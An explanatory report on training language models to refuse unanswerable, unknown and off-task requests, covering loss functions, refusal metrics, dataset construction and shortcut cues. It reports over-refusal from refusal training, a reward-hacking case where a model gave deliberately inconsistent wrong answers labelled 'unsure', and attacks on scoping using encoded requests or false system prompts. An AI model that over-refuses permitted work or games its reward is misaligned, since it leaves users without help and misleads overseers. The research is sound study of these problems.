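# Training language models to decline unanswerable and off-task requests

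## What a trained refusal is, and how it is measured

A trained refusal is a reply such as "I don't know" or "I can't help with that" which a language model gives because its developers fine-tuned it to. Without such training, models tend to answer everything, even when they can only make something up. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the research, reports that training on examples of refusal makes models refuse more, sometimes too much, and that researchers disagree about what the model learns from it. The model may learn a general skill that carries over to kinds of questions that were not in its training set, or it may only react to cues that happened to mark the refusals there. A third possibility is that its ability to distinguish when to answer from when to refuse is limited by the variety of its training examples.

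Suppose a manufacturer puts an assistant on its website to answer questions about a dishwasher, with the manual in its prompt. A customer writes that the display shows an error code and asks which part to replace, but doesn't give the code. Nobody could answer without the code, so this is an unanswerable question. A second customer asks which company supplied the pump in the 2016 version. The answer is in the manufacturer's files, but it isn't in the manual and the model never learned it, so this is an unknown question. A third customer asks for a poem for her sister's wedding. The model could probably write a decent one, but the assistant is only meant to answer questions about the dishwasher, so this is an off-task request.

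No model can answer the question about the missing error code. Whether the pump question is unknown depends on the model, so researchers have to test for it. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, count a question as known if the model answered it correctly before refusal training and as unknown if it didn't. The poem request is off-task only because of where the manufacturer deployed the model, and a general chatbot should answer it. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, call confining a model to its job "scoping", and give shopping bots that offer coding advice as an example of what it should prevent.

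All three differ from refusing a harmful request, which a model declines because answering could cause harm, rather than because the answer is missing, unknown to the model or outside its job.

### Two ways to train a refusal

The plainest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues a model's training on pairs of prompts and desired replies. Yunis and colleagues give the model 2,048 prompts from the permitted tasks, paired with correct answers, and 2,048 prompts from other tasks, all paired with the same sentence: "I cannot answer that." The model reads a prompt and assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of the target reply. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the cross-entropy loss, which for a prompt x and a reply of T tokens y₁ … y_T is

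L = −(1/T) Σ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the model gives the token "I" a probability of 0.01 as the first token after the request for a poem. That token adds about 4.6 to the sum. Once training raises the probability to 0.9, it adds about 0.1. The first words largely determine whether the model refuses, because a reply that begins "I cannot" will usually continue as a refusal.

The sum includes only the reply, not the prompt. Yunis and colleagues exclude the prompt because a fine-tuning set can be small, and a model also trained to predict the prompts might overfit to them. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for unknown questions, likewise computes the loss only on the answer and the expression of confidence or doubt that follows it.

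Under this objective, the target sentence is the same whatever the reason for declining, and the loss has no term for the reason. The model can therefore lower the loss by using any feature of the prompt that separates the requests to decline from the others, whether or not the developer intended the model to use that feature. Most of the dispute about what models learn from refusal training stems from this.

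In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own replies instead of learning from a target sentence. A scoring rule gives each reply a reward, and training makes high-reward replies more likely. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several replies to the same question. Each reply's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update favours replies with a positive advantage, so a refusal becomes more likely only if its reward is above the group's average.

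In their example, a group has two replies, a refusal and an invented answer. If a correct answer scores +1 and anything else scores −1, both replies score −1 and both advantages are zero, so training does not encourage refusing. If a refusal scores 0 instead, and the other scores stay the same, the group average is −0.5, and the advantage is +1 for the refusal and −1 for the invented answer. If the second reply had been correct, the refusal would have scored below the average and training would have discouraged it.

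Under this rule, a model whose answer has probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 if it answers and 0 if it refuses, so answering is better when p is above one half. Under the two-valued rule, a refusal scores the same as a mistake, so guessing never scores worse than refusing.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, under each rule and averaged the results over four question-answering benchmarks, without giving the model documents to consult. Under the two-valued rule, the model answered 36.7% of questions correctly and 63.3% wrongly, and never refused. Under the three-valued rule, it answered 31.0% correctly and 20.5% wrongly, and declined the remaining 48.5%. The three-valued rule therefore reduced correct answers by almost six percentage points and wrong answers by about two thirds, which is an improvement if wrong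 answers do enough harm to outweigh the lost correct ones.

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trains a model to abstain on unanswerable questions, using a scoring rule that requires each question to be labelled answerable or unanswerable in advance. On an unanswerable question, the model scores 0.3 for "I don't know" and a further 0.7 if it also identifies what is missing, which a small second model checks against a reference. On an answerable question, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1, so a wrong guess scores higher than admitting ignorance. That is defensible if the aim is to catch defective questions, but it would be a poor rule for questions whose answers the model doesn't know. Training for either aim can be described as teaching a model to say "I don't know", but Wei and colleagues score that reply above a wrong answer.

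### Counting right and wrong refusals

To score refusals, a researcher first labels every test request as one to answer or one to decline. The model can then answer rightly, answer wrongly, refuse rightly or refuse wrongly. Answering wrongly covers two cases, which Wen and colleagues count separately:

| | Correct answer | Any other answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to answer | answered rightly | answered wrongly | refused wrongly |
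| Request to decline | (cannot occur) | answered wrongly | refused rightly |

For off-task requests the lower row can look odd. A lovely wedding poem from the dishwasher assistant still counts as answered wrongly.

The refusal rate on requests to be declined is the share of requests in the table's lower row that the model refuses. The over-refusal rate is the share of requests in the upper row that it refuses. Accuracy on answered questions is the share of the model's answers, across both rows, that are correct.

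Definitions vary between papers, and the differences can change the results considerably. Liang and colleagues compute accuracy on answered questions from the upper row alone, which gives a higher figure because it leaves out answers to unanswerable questions. Wen and colleagues call the refusal rate "abstention recall", and their printed formula adds wrong answers from the upper row to the denominator, in effect treating every question the model got wrong as one it should have declined. An and Xu use only the lower row, as this report does. Elsewhere, "refusal rate" often means refusals as a share of all questions.

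Four models take a hypothetical test with 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions. When they answer an answerable question, they are right nine times out of ten. The first model refuses every question. The second refuses 90 of each kind, picked at random. The third refuses 90 of the unanswerable questions and 10 of the answerable ones. The fourth never refuses.

| Model | Refusal rate on requests to be declined | Over-refusal rate | Accuracy on answered questions |
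|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | undefined |
| Refuses 90 of each at random | 90% | 90% | 45% |
| Refuses 90 unanswerable, 10 answerable | 90% | 10% | 81% |
| Never refuses | 0% | 0% | 45% |

The first model refuses everything, so it has the best refusal rate but is useless because it gives no correct answers. The third model's refusal rate is ten points lower, but it is far better because it also gives 81 correct answers. The random refuser has the same refusal rate as the third model, but its accuracy on the questions it answers is exactly that of a model that never refuses, because its refusals don't depend on the question.

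Some researchers combine the outcomes into one number. An and Xu compute one F1 score for answering and another for refusing. Each combines how often the model is right when it makes that choice with how often it makes that choice when it should. They then take the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is closer to the lower one. By this formula, the third model above scores 0.85, the random refuser 0.24 and the other two zero. OffTopicEval, a benchmark for off-task requests, also uses a harmonic mean.

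Some real training runs produce models that refuse nearly everything. An and Xu reward a model for labelling an answer "sure" when it agrees with most of the model's sampled answers to the question, and "unsure" otherwise. They treat "unsure" as a refusal. When they removed the separate reward for being correct, the model learned to give wrong answers that disagreed with one another and label them "unsure", which earned the full labelling reward. Its F1 was high for refusing and close to zero for answering.

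In a milder case from Liang and colleagues, a model refused 68.1% of unanswerable questions and 20.4% of answerable ones with the penalty for needless refusals in place. Without the penalty, it refused 82.4% and 36.2%, and correct answers to answerable questions fell from 57.2% to 46.1%. If a paper reported only the refusal rate on unanswerable questions, the version without the penalty would look about 14 points better. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* that even without training, a prompt that asks for caution raises the refusal rate but doesn't improve the choice of what to refuse.

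All of these measures also depend on deciding whether a reply is a refusal, and there is no standard way to do that. Yunis and colleagues search the first 30 characters for nine expressions such as "cannot", "sorry" and "unable", and the results matched their own reading of 90 sample replies. Liang and colleagues require "I don't know" inside a prescribed marker. In An and Xu's set-up, the model always answers first, so a reply that contains the right answer can still count as a refusal. Wen and colleagues describe partial refusals, in which the model says it can't answer and then offers a guess. A search for opening words would count that as a refusal, even though the user has received an answer.

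### Four degrees of unseen

Researchers normally test on requests that the model did not see in training, but these "unseen" requests vary widely in how much they differ from the training set.

The test closest to the training data uses new questions from the same task, which the researcher sets aside before training. Yunis and colleagues reserve at least a fifth of each dataset this way. Success shows that the model did more than memorise individual prompts, though this is less certain with public benchmarks. *RefusalBench* (2025) warns that newer models can memorise or overfit to a fixed set of questions.

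Some tests use new topics or tasks, which are further from the training data. Zhang and colleagues divide a question set by subject, train on half of the subjects and test on the rest. Yunis and colleagues train a model to analyse the sentiment of reviews and to decline four other kinds of task, such as summarising and writing stories, then test it on school mathematics and recipe requests.

Results for these two degrees can differ widely. Liang and colleagues built their main test from the same sources, and by the same procedure, as their fine-tuning data, so most of it measures refusal on new items. The refusal rate on unanswerable questions in that test rose from 9.4% to 68.1%. On two benchmarks kept out of training, the rate rose from 30.0% to 40.1% and from 82.3% to 91.4%, and only the second had little room to rise. Someone who saw only the main test result would expect a much bigger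 change in a deployed model than the other two results support.

The third degree is a new reason for refusing. For example, a model that has learned to decline when information is missing, as with the absent error code, is asked a question with a false premise, such as how to switch off the camera inside the dishwasher's door when there is no camera. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets that cover reasons for declining including unknown answers, underspecified questions, false premises, subjective questions and outdated information, so a researcher can train on some of these reasons and test on others. Going from unanswerable questions to off-task requests would be a larger change of the same kind, because an off-task request has nothing wrong with it.

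A test at the last degree rephrases the request or removes the instruction. Refusal training usually wraps each request in fixed text, and the test usually keeps that text. Yunis and colleagues use a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before the user's message) in both training and testing, and it names the permitted task and dictates the refusal sentence. Zhang and colleagues use the same words in training and testing to ask the model whether it is sure, and An and Xu reuse their whole template. Yunis and colleagues do change the wording in a separate set of attacks, for instance by encoding the request as a string of letters and digits or by adding a false system prompt, and they find that none of their methods comes close to resisting these attacks perfectly.

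Passing a later one of these degrees doesn't imply passing the earlier ones. A model might refuse well on ten new topics when the familiar instruction precedes each request, but stop refusing on its own training questions when the instruction is removed. A model that has learned refusal as a skill should keep refusing when the topic or the wording changes, while one that reacts to cues would keep refusing only if the change leaves the cue in place.

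## How training examples of refusal are made

The cues a model can react to depend on where its refusal examples came from. The easiest source is another dataset, and Yunis and colleagues took their off-task prompts from one. Borrowed prompts usually differ from the permitted ones in length, layout and vocabulary as well as in purpose, and the model can use any of these differences as a cue. To get refusal examples that look more like requests the model should answer, developers have people or a language model write them, or alter answerable questions by rule.

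### Examples from people

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) describes SQuAD 2.0, a dataset that adds 53,775 unanswerable questions to an existing set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Crowdworkers hired online read a passage and wrote up to five questions that couldn't be answered from it. One passage mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The passage doesn't give the name, but a careless reader could mistake the Bald Eagle Protection Act for the answer.

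Rajpurkar and colleagues wanted each question to be relevant to its passage, because otherwise a system could find the unanswerable ones by counting the words that question and passage share. They also wanted the passage to contain a plausible wrong answer. If a question asks for a company and the passage mentions none, a system can abstain without understanding the question or the passage.

They then compared these human-written questions with two kinds of unanswerable question that a program can produce. For the first kind, the program pairs an existing question with a different paragraph from the same article. For the second, it replaces names and numbers in a question with similar ones, or words with their antonyms. The researchers trained and tested the same three reading systems on each kind and scored them by F1, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with the correct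 answer and gives full marks for a correct abstention. The best system scored 67.6 on the human-written questions, 83.0 on the mismatched paragraphs and 89.6 on the word swaps. When systems wrongly answered a human-written unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the plausible answer the worker had marked. These systems are far weaker than current language models, but the comparison is useful because the articles and the answerable questions stayed the same.

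The human-written questions were generally easy to detect, though, according to a 2019 analysis by Yatskar cited in *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024). Many had a false premise, were off topic or arbitrarily combined names from the passage.

People can also collect questions instead of writing them. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset called SelfAware. The researchers gathered 2,858 candidate questions from websites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks, and kept the 1,032 that three annotators independently judged unanswerable, such as "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?" They added 2,337 answerable questions from three existing question-answering datasets, choosing those closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones.

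That choice brings the topics closer together but can't remove every difference in style. People on Quora ask about the future, their preferences and the meaning of life, while the other datasets mostly contain questions about facts in an article. A model could therefore do well on part of the set by learning to decline anything that starts with "would you rather".

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, object that SelfAware doesn't test a model's awareness of its own knowledge. "Do you like to go to the mountains?" counts as unanswerable whichever model or person has to answer it, so sorting the questions takes only reading comprehension. This is a good objection to SelfAware as a test of unknown questions, but it matters less for training refusals of unanswerable ones, where the model should go by the question's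 content. The worry there is that the model could sort the questions equally well by recognizing Quora's style.

The CLINC150 dataset supplies off-task requests. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) defines 150 things a user might want from a voice assistant, such as setting an alarm or paying a bill, and presents 1,200 queries that match none of them. A question about last night's football score, for example, would fall outside the list. Some of the 1,200 were mistakes, and these are valuable because the workers who wrote them were trying to write a permitted request. The rest came from tasks designed to elicit off-task queries, but only about 69% of the queries from those tasks were off-task, because it is easy to match one of 150 permitted purposes by accident.

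Researchers still use the set. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) tests on 1,000 off-task queries and 4,500 permitted ones from it, and mentions two earlier papers that discarded the off-task queries.

### Questions altered by rule

A program can easily turn thousands of answerable questions into unanswerable ones. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called UnknownBench, which includes questions in which a non-existent concept replaces a random noun. For example, "How much salt does the water softener need?" might become "How much salt does the water florvane need?" Other questions in the benchmark are about plausible concepts with invented names.

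The altered question keeps the length and most of the wording of the original, which is an advantage over borrowed prompts. However, because the altered question contains an invented word, a model trained on many such pairs could learn to decline whenever it encounters an unfamiliar word, and then refuse a question about a product released last month.

Questions made by swapping a word aren't especially easy for models that haven't trained on them. Becker and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on ordinary instructions, and it refused 50.7% of the questions with a replaced noun and 43.9% of those about invented concepts. The systems that Rajpurkar and colleagues trained on word swaps handled word swaps well. The models, questions and scores differ too much for a direct comparison, but we would expect this pattern if the systems trained on word swaps had learned the rule that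 produced the examples.

Altering a question may not change its meaning. *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?* (2024) describes an attempt to negate the query "are there restrictions for carry-ons on Delta" with GPT-4. GPT-4 produced "are there no restrictions for carry-ons on delta", which is still a question about the carry-on rules. A developer who used the altered query as a refusal example would train an airline's assistant to refuse a question it should answer.

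### Examples from a language model

A language model can write more varied refusal examples than a rule can produce, and can write them much more cheaply than people can. Synthetic Unanswerable Math used models to write unanswerable mathematics problems, and CantTalkAboutThis used them to write conversations in which the user wanders off topic.

To build ELOQ, a dataset of questions about news articles, Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2025) rely on the tendency of models to make things up. They first have a model list the claims in an article. They then hide a third of the claims and ask the model to fill the gaps without seeing the article. They do the same with the other two thirds and repeat the cycle several times, so the claims drift away from the article but stay close to its subject. The model then deletes any claim that the article supports, writes a question about each remaining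 one and discards the questions that the article can answer.

One of the articles is about Justin Jefferson, an American football player. The resulting question is how his catching ability influenced the Minnesota Vikings' decision to pick him in the first round of the 2020 draft "despite his lack of speed". The article contains nothing about that decision. A system that searched only for Jefferson's name would find it and might answer.

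The full set has about 10,000 unanswerable questions and 9,000 answerable ones. Both kinds average 16 words, so average length doesn't distinguish them. Human annotators checked 216 questions and found 11 labeled incorrectly, an accuracy of 94.91%.

Other cues may remain. An unanswerable question in ELOQ starts from an invented claim, so it may take more for granted than an answerable one. The question about Jefferson, for example, assumes that he lacks speed. The final filter can also remove some of the best examples, because it discards unanswerable questions that the model mislabels as answered by the article. Developers would want to train on exactly the questions that a model gets wrong.

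Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, used GPT-4o to write system prompts and, for each one, user prompts that were on or off topic. For example, a system prompt might describe a bot that answers questions about healthcare policy, and an off-topic user prompt might ask for a Python program. The researchers varied the subject, length and language, and added random words to the instructions for more variety, producing over two million pairs. They used a small part of these to train a detector that screens requests before the assistant sees them, so the assistant itself received no refusal training.

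### Why a held-out test can miss the cue

Chua and colleagues tried two designs for the detector. The better one scored an F1 of 0.99 on 17,201 pairs kept out of training. This F1 is calculated like An and Xu's score for refusing, but counts flags instead of refusals.

GPT-4o wrote both the training pairs and the test pairs, though, so testing on held-out pairs can't reveal a pattern in its writing that appears in both sets. For example, if it tended to write off-topic requests as short commands and on-topic ones as polite questions, a detector could learn only that difference, score well on the held-out pairs, and then flag customers who write tersely.

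Testing a detector on data from other generators can reveal whether it relies on GPT-4o's quirks. The same detector scored 0.99 on 326 pairs from Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 0.96 on 29,635 pairs from Llama 3.1 405B. For the second design, Chua and colleagues report an F1 of 0.99 on the Llama pairs, but the two figures it combines, 0.97 and 0.90, give about 0.93. Either way the drop is small, so GPT-4o's quirks can't explain most of the original score.

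The result is weaker evidence about requests close to the assistant's job. GPT-4o mini, without training on these pairs, scored 0.97 when the researchers asked it to classify the original test set. Most of the off-topic requests must therefore have been easy to recognise, as a request for Python code from a healthcare bot would be. Other language models may well write similarly obvious off-topic requests, in which case changing the generator won't make the test much harder.

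On JailbreakBench, an outside collection of harmful and harmless requests, the F1 was 0.72 for the first design and 0.83 for the second. These scores may not accurately measure how well the detector works outside synthetic data, because Chua and colleagues gave each request a random system prompt, and a harmless request is usually off-topic for a randomly chosen assistant too. If the test counted those requests as on-topic, some of the detector's answers were marked wrong when they were correct.

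Cues can also arise when the refusal examples are ordinary questions that the model got wrong. Seo and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, and found that in many subjects it got nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. A classifier could predict most of its errors from the subject alone, so a model trained to refuse the questions it got wrong could learn to decline a whole subject, including questions it can answer. The form of a question can also be a cue, because a model that guesses will get about half of two-option questions right but almost no open questions.

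### Keeping or deleting the passage

The simplest way to make a refusal example for document question answering is to leave out the document. Refusing is then correct because nothing in the prompt supplies an answer. But the model can learn to decline only when the document is missing, whereas most unanswerable questions in use will come with a document that lacks the answer.

*Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tested how much this matters. One of its examples pairs a question about the Western Bloc with a passage about the Eastern Bloc. One version of the training set kept such non-answering passages, and the other left the passage field blank. The questions, labels, surrounding instructions and all the answerable examples were identical in both.

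The researchers trained probes, which the study calls "readouts", on two language models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from Alibaba and Gemma-2-9B-it from Google, without changing the models themselves. A probe is a small classifier. Here, it takes the model's internal activations just before the reply begins and predicts whether the passage answers the question. The results therefore concern what a classifier can learn from each kind of example, and they are only indirect evidence about how a model would reply after refusal training.

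A probe trained only on refusal examples without passages might simply have its threshold in the wrong place. To allow for this, the researchers recalibrated both probes on the same labelled examples, all with their passages, by fitting a curve that turns each probe's scores into probabilities. They then tested the probes on 1,312 new questions from SQuAD 2.0, half of them unanswerable, and 1,280 from RepLiQA, a set of questions about fictional documents, of which 260 were unanswerable. Every test question came with its passage.

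They report two measures. The Brier loss is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability that the passage answers the question, and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always predicting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

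| Test set and model | Brier loss, passages kept | Brier loss, passages deleted | AUROC, passages kept | AUROC, passages deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, Qwen | 0.088 | 0.106 | 0.947 | 0.923 |
| SQuAD 2.0, Gemma | 0.099 | 0.121 | 0.934 | 0.904 |
| RepLiQA, Qwen | 0.028 | 0.047 | 0.996 | 0.984 |
| RepLiQA, Gemma | 0.042 | 0.064 | 0.992 | 0.978 |

Keeping the passages gave better results in all four cases, even after recalibration. Recalibration couldn't close the gap because moving a threshold or stretching the probabilities doesn't change how the questions are ranked, and the probes trained without passages ranked them worse, as measured by AUROC. The researchers compared the AUROCs only after seeing the results. The comparison they had planned adds a second signal, the probability the model gives to the prescribed refusal. The Brier loss in that comparison was also lower with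 the passages kept. On SQuAD 2.0 it was 0.085 against 0.095 for Qwen and 0.095 against 0.110 for Gemma. On RepLiQA it was 0.029 against 0.051 for Qwen and 0.043 against 0.064 for Gemma.

The same study shows how a test can hide this problem. While choosing which layer of each model to use, the researchers took the probes trained on unanswerable questions without passages and tested them on held-out examples. The AUROC was between 0.998 and 1.000 when the unanswerable test questions also had no passage. When those questions had their passages, it ranged from 0.534 to 0.924, depending on the model and layer. Someone who made both the training and the test examples by deleting passages would have thought the classifier almost perfect, even though it could, in the worst case, do little better than guess on real inputs.

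The advantage of keeping the passages doesn't hold for every kind of probe. The main results use logistic regression. With a simpler probe based on the difference between the two classes' average activations, deletion did slightly better for Gemma on both datasets in the planned comparison. Deleting a passage also changes both the length and the content of the prompt, so the experiment can't show which change made the probe worse.

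Length may well explain the probes' results on RepLiQA. A classifier given only the number of words in the question and passage reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares it got right in each class) of 0.953, while the probes trained with passages reached 0.916 for Qwen and 0.868 for Gemma. Keeping the passages also helped the word-count classifier, lowering its Brier loss from 0.099 to 0.041. The RepLiQA results therefore don't show that either probe learned anything about whether the passage answers the question. On SQuAD 2.0, the word-count classifier and two others that used only surface features scored between 0.506 and 0.543, close to guessing, so the SQuAD results are much stronger evidence.

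The researchers also used the probes to decide whether to keep each of the models' answers to the 11,873 questions in SQuAD 2.0's development set or replace it with a refusal. They chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on a separate sample of answers. Training the probes with passages, rather than with the passages deleted, raised F1 from 78.71 to 82.70 for Qwen and from 76.92 to 78.85 for Gemma. Without a probe, Qwen scored 81.51 and Gemma 70.65. Qwen therefore scored lower with the probe trained on deleted passages than with no probe, and its gain from the better probe was too small to be sure of.

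These gains came with more wrong answers. For Qwen, the probe trained with the passages kept let through 502 more exactly correct answers than the one trained with them deleted, but also 102 more answers to unanswerable questions. For Gemma, it let through 430 more correct answers and 291 more wrong ones. Leaving partly correct answers aside, keeping the passages stops being worthwhile for Gemma once a wrong answer does about one and a half times as much harm as a correct answer does good, and for Qwen once it does nearly five times as much. A developer who wants to penalize wrong answers more heavily than F1 does would choose a stricter threshold, and keeping the passages still gave the higher F1 in the two stricter settings that the study tested.

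### What makes a near-miss example useful

A near-miss example is a refusal example that closely resembles a request the model should answer. The two requirements for SQuAD 2.0 are a good start: the question should be on the same subject as the passage, and the passage should contain something that could pass for an answer. Off-task examples should be similarly close to the assistant's task. A request for a wedding poem is a poor refusal example for the dishwasher assistant because the model can use almost any feature to distinguish it from questions about error codes. A question about an error code on the same manufacturer's tumble dryer is much better because the model has to consider which machine the assistant is for.

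Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried something similar in a smaller experiment. Each item described a situation, such as an interview with a teenager and a middle-aged man about new technology, and asked which of them found it exhausting to keep up. Adding one sentence made the question answerable. For the refusal examples, the researchers either added nothing or added an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as one saying that both people carried a small notebook. After recalibration, Qwen probes trained with the irrelevant sentence had a balanced accuracy of 0.969 on new situations, compared with 0.898 for those trained with nothing added. For Gemma, the figures were 0.935 and 0.920, a difference within the margin of error.

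But a classifier that used only which words occurred in the text scored above 0.989 on the same task. The researchers had matched the examples for length but still left a cue in the vocabulary. A developer can check for such cues before training by running crude classifiers on the examples, such as one that counts words and one that is given the question without the passage. If either separates the refusals from the rest, the model may be able to do so in the same way.

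Pairing examples removes many of these cues. If the same question appears with a passage that answers it and with one that doesn't, the model can't use the question alone to decide whether to refuse. For off-task requests, the developer can vary the system prompt instead, so that the model should write the wedding poem as a general assistant and decline it as the dishwasher assistant. For unknown questions, the wording can't show whether the model can answer, so the known and unknown examples should at least cover the same subjects and take the same form.

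The closer an example comes to an answerable request, the harder it is to label. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of their unanswerable questions and found that the passage did answer seven of them. Mislabeling like this trains the model to refuse requests it should answer, so near-miss examples need human checking more than borrowed prompts do.

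## The case that refusal is a skill that transfers

A cue in the training set does harm only if the model comes to rely on it, and if refusal is a skill, the model mostly won't. On this view, pre-training has already given the model some ability to tell questions it can answer from questions it can't, and refusal examples mainly teach it to act on that ability. A few thousand examples of one kind should then produce sensible refusals on subjects, tasks and reasons for refusing that the examples never covered.

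Zhang and colleagues make the strongest version of this claim in *R-Tuning*. They call refusal a "meta-skill" that doesn't depend on any particular task and improves when a model trains on several. Their main evidence comes from questions whose answers the model doesn't know. Two later studies report similar transfer for unanswerable questions and off-task requests. All three found large increases in refusals of requests unlike those in training. But a model that refuses everything would show the same increase, so the case depends on whether the models still answered the unfamiliar requests they should have.

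### Doubting answers to unknown questions

Zhang and colleagues argue that models acquire almost all their knowledge in pre-training. Fine-tuning a model to answer questions whose answers it never learned therefore teaches it to guess. To avoid this, they have the pre-trained model answer every training question once, then sort the questions by whether its answer matches the reference answer.

The training text for each question contains the correct answer, followed by "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" The text ends with "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it had not. For the question about the dishwasher pump, the model would learn to give the supplier's name and then say that it is unsure. In tests, the researchers add the same "Are you sure" question after the model's answer and count "I am unsure" as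 a refusal. The user of a real assistant would still see the answer unless the developer hid it.

A variant instead replaces the target answer to each question the model got wrong with one of 16 expressions, such as "It is impossible to know". This produces a plain refusal, but the model no longer trains on the correct answers to those questions. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) adopts *R-Tuning* because it is so common. The paper describes targets like those of the replacement variant, with "I don't know" for questions beyond the model's knowledge.

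Another variant sorts the questions without reference answers. The model answers each question ten times, with some randomness, and the researchers compute the entropy of its answers:

u = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of the ten attempts that gave answer a. Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0, an even split between two answers gives 0.69, and ten different answers give 2.30. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get "I am unsure". A fixed half is a crude choice, because a model that can answer most of the questions correctly will learn to say it is unsure about some of those. The method will also count a mistake as knowledge if the model makes it consistently.

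To score the results, Zhang and colleagues rank a model's answers from most to least confident and compute average precision (AP). For a ranking of n answers, the usual formula is

AP = Σ [R(k) − R(k−1)] × P(k), summed from k = 1 to n

where P(k) is the share of the top k answers that are correct, and R(k) is the share of all the correct answers that appear in the top k. If two of four answers are correct, ranking them first and second gives an AP of 1, while ranking them third and fourth gives 0.42. On a large test, a random ranking scores about the same as the model's accuracy.

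A model can't raise its AP by refusing more often, because AP depends only on the order of the answers, but for the same reason AP doesn't show how often the model would refuse. AP also rises when the model answers more questions correctly, so a higher AP doesn't necessarily mean the model is better at recognizing which answers to doubt.

The researchers trained three early open models, OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, on some subjects from ParaRel and tested them on others. They did the same with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The comparison models trained on the same questions with only the correct answers. Confidence for the comparison models is the probability they assign to their answer, while R-Tuning combines that probability with the probability of "sure".

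| AP on unseen subjects | R-Tuning | Entropy variant | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, 3B | 69.41 | 71.98 | 68.42 |
| ParaRel, 7B | 74.61 | 76.44 | 78.08 |
| ParaRel, 13B | 77.30 | 80.87 | 64.12 |
| MMLU, 3B | 24.75 | 25.52 | 26.08 |
| MMLU, 7B | 68.69 | 67.70 | 66.38 |
| MMLU, 13B | 77.41 | 72.66 | 67.38 |

R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in four of the six comparisons. Its biggest win, on ParaRel with the 13B model, was largely due to a drop in the ordinary model's score, which was 14 points lower at 13B than at 7B. R-Tuning's score rose by less than three points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model's confidence was poorly calibrated, though an unlucky training run could also produce such a drop. The 3B results on MMLU are uninformative because they are close to what guessing among four options would give.

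A better argument for transfer comes from comparing the entropy variant with a model that measures its uncertainty at test time. That model had ordinary fine-tuning. It answers each test question ten times and takes the share of the most common answer as its confidence. This method should be hard to beat because it uses the model's actual behaviour on the question. But on unseen subjects, the entropy variant had a higher AP in all six comparisons. On ParaRel, for example, the 13B entropy variant scored 80.87, against 69.12 for the 13B model that measured its uncertainty at test time.

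The entropy variant's confidence also matched its accuracy more closely than repeated answering's did on unseen ParaRel subjects. Its expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across answers grouped by confidence, was between 0.054 and 0.132, compared with 0.258 to 0.291 for repeated answering. A model that had only learned which training subjects to doubt would be unlikely to do this well.

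Some of the AP gain reflects better answers, though. On unseen ParaRel subjects, the 13B model was right 48.40% of the time with the entropy variant and 40.77% with ordinary fine-tuning. Another result also counts against the claim that the model learned a general ability to recognize uncertainty. When Zhang and colleagues used the entropy variant's probability of "sure" to rank the ordinary model's answers on these subjects, AP fell to between 47.81 and 50.52, only six to ten points above the accuracy of those answers. The probability of "sure" may be useful only for ranking a model's own answers. Or it may add little, with most of the ranking coming from the probability of the answer, which is available without any refusal training.

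### Is it a meta-skill?

The name "meta-skill" comes from an experiment that trained models on five datasets together and tested them on a sixth, HaluEval-QA. R-Tuning had higher average precision than ordinary fine-tuning at every model size: 73.85 against 72.11 for the 3B model, 77.17 against 76.22 for the 7B and 80.36 against 75.73 for the 13B.

These gains are modest, and the sixth dataset may not differ much from the other five. One HaluEval-QA question is which of two tennis players won more Grand Slam titles, and it comes with a passage about one of them. A question in HotpotQA, one of the training sets, is which of two magazines started first, and it also comes with passages.

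Results on the training tasks varied too much for refusal to be a skill that is independent of the task. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the 7B model scored almost 16 points higher on HotpotQA but about 10 points lower on both MMLU and WiCE, a set of claims to check against evidence. Testing whether training on more tasks improves the skill would require comparing models trained on one dataset with models trained on five, using the same unseen test. The HaluEval-QA results don't provide this comparison because they all come from models trained on five datasets.

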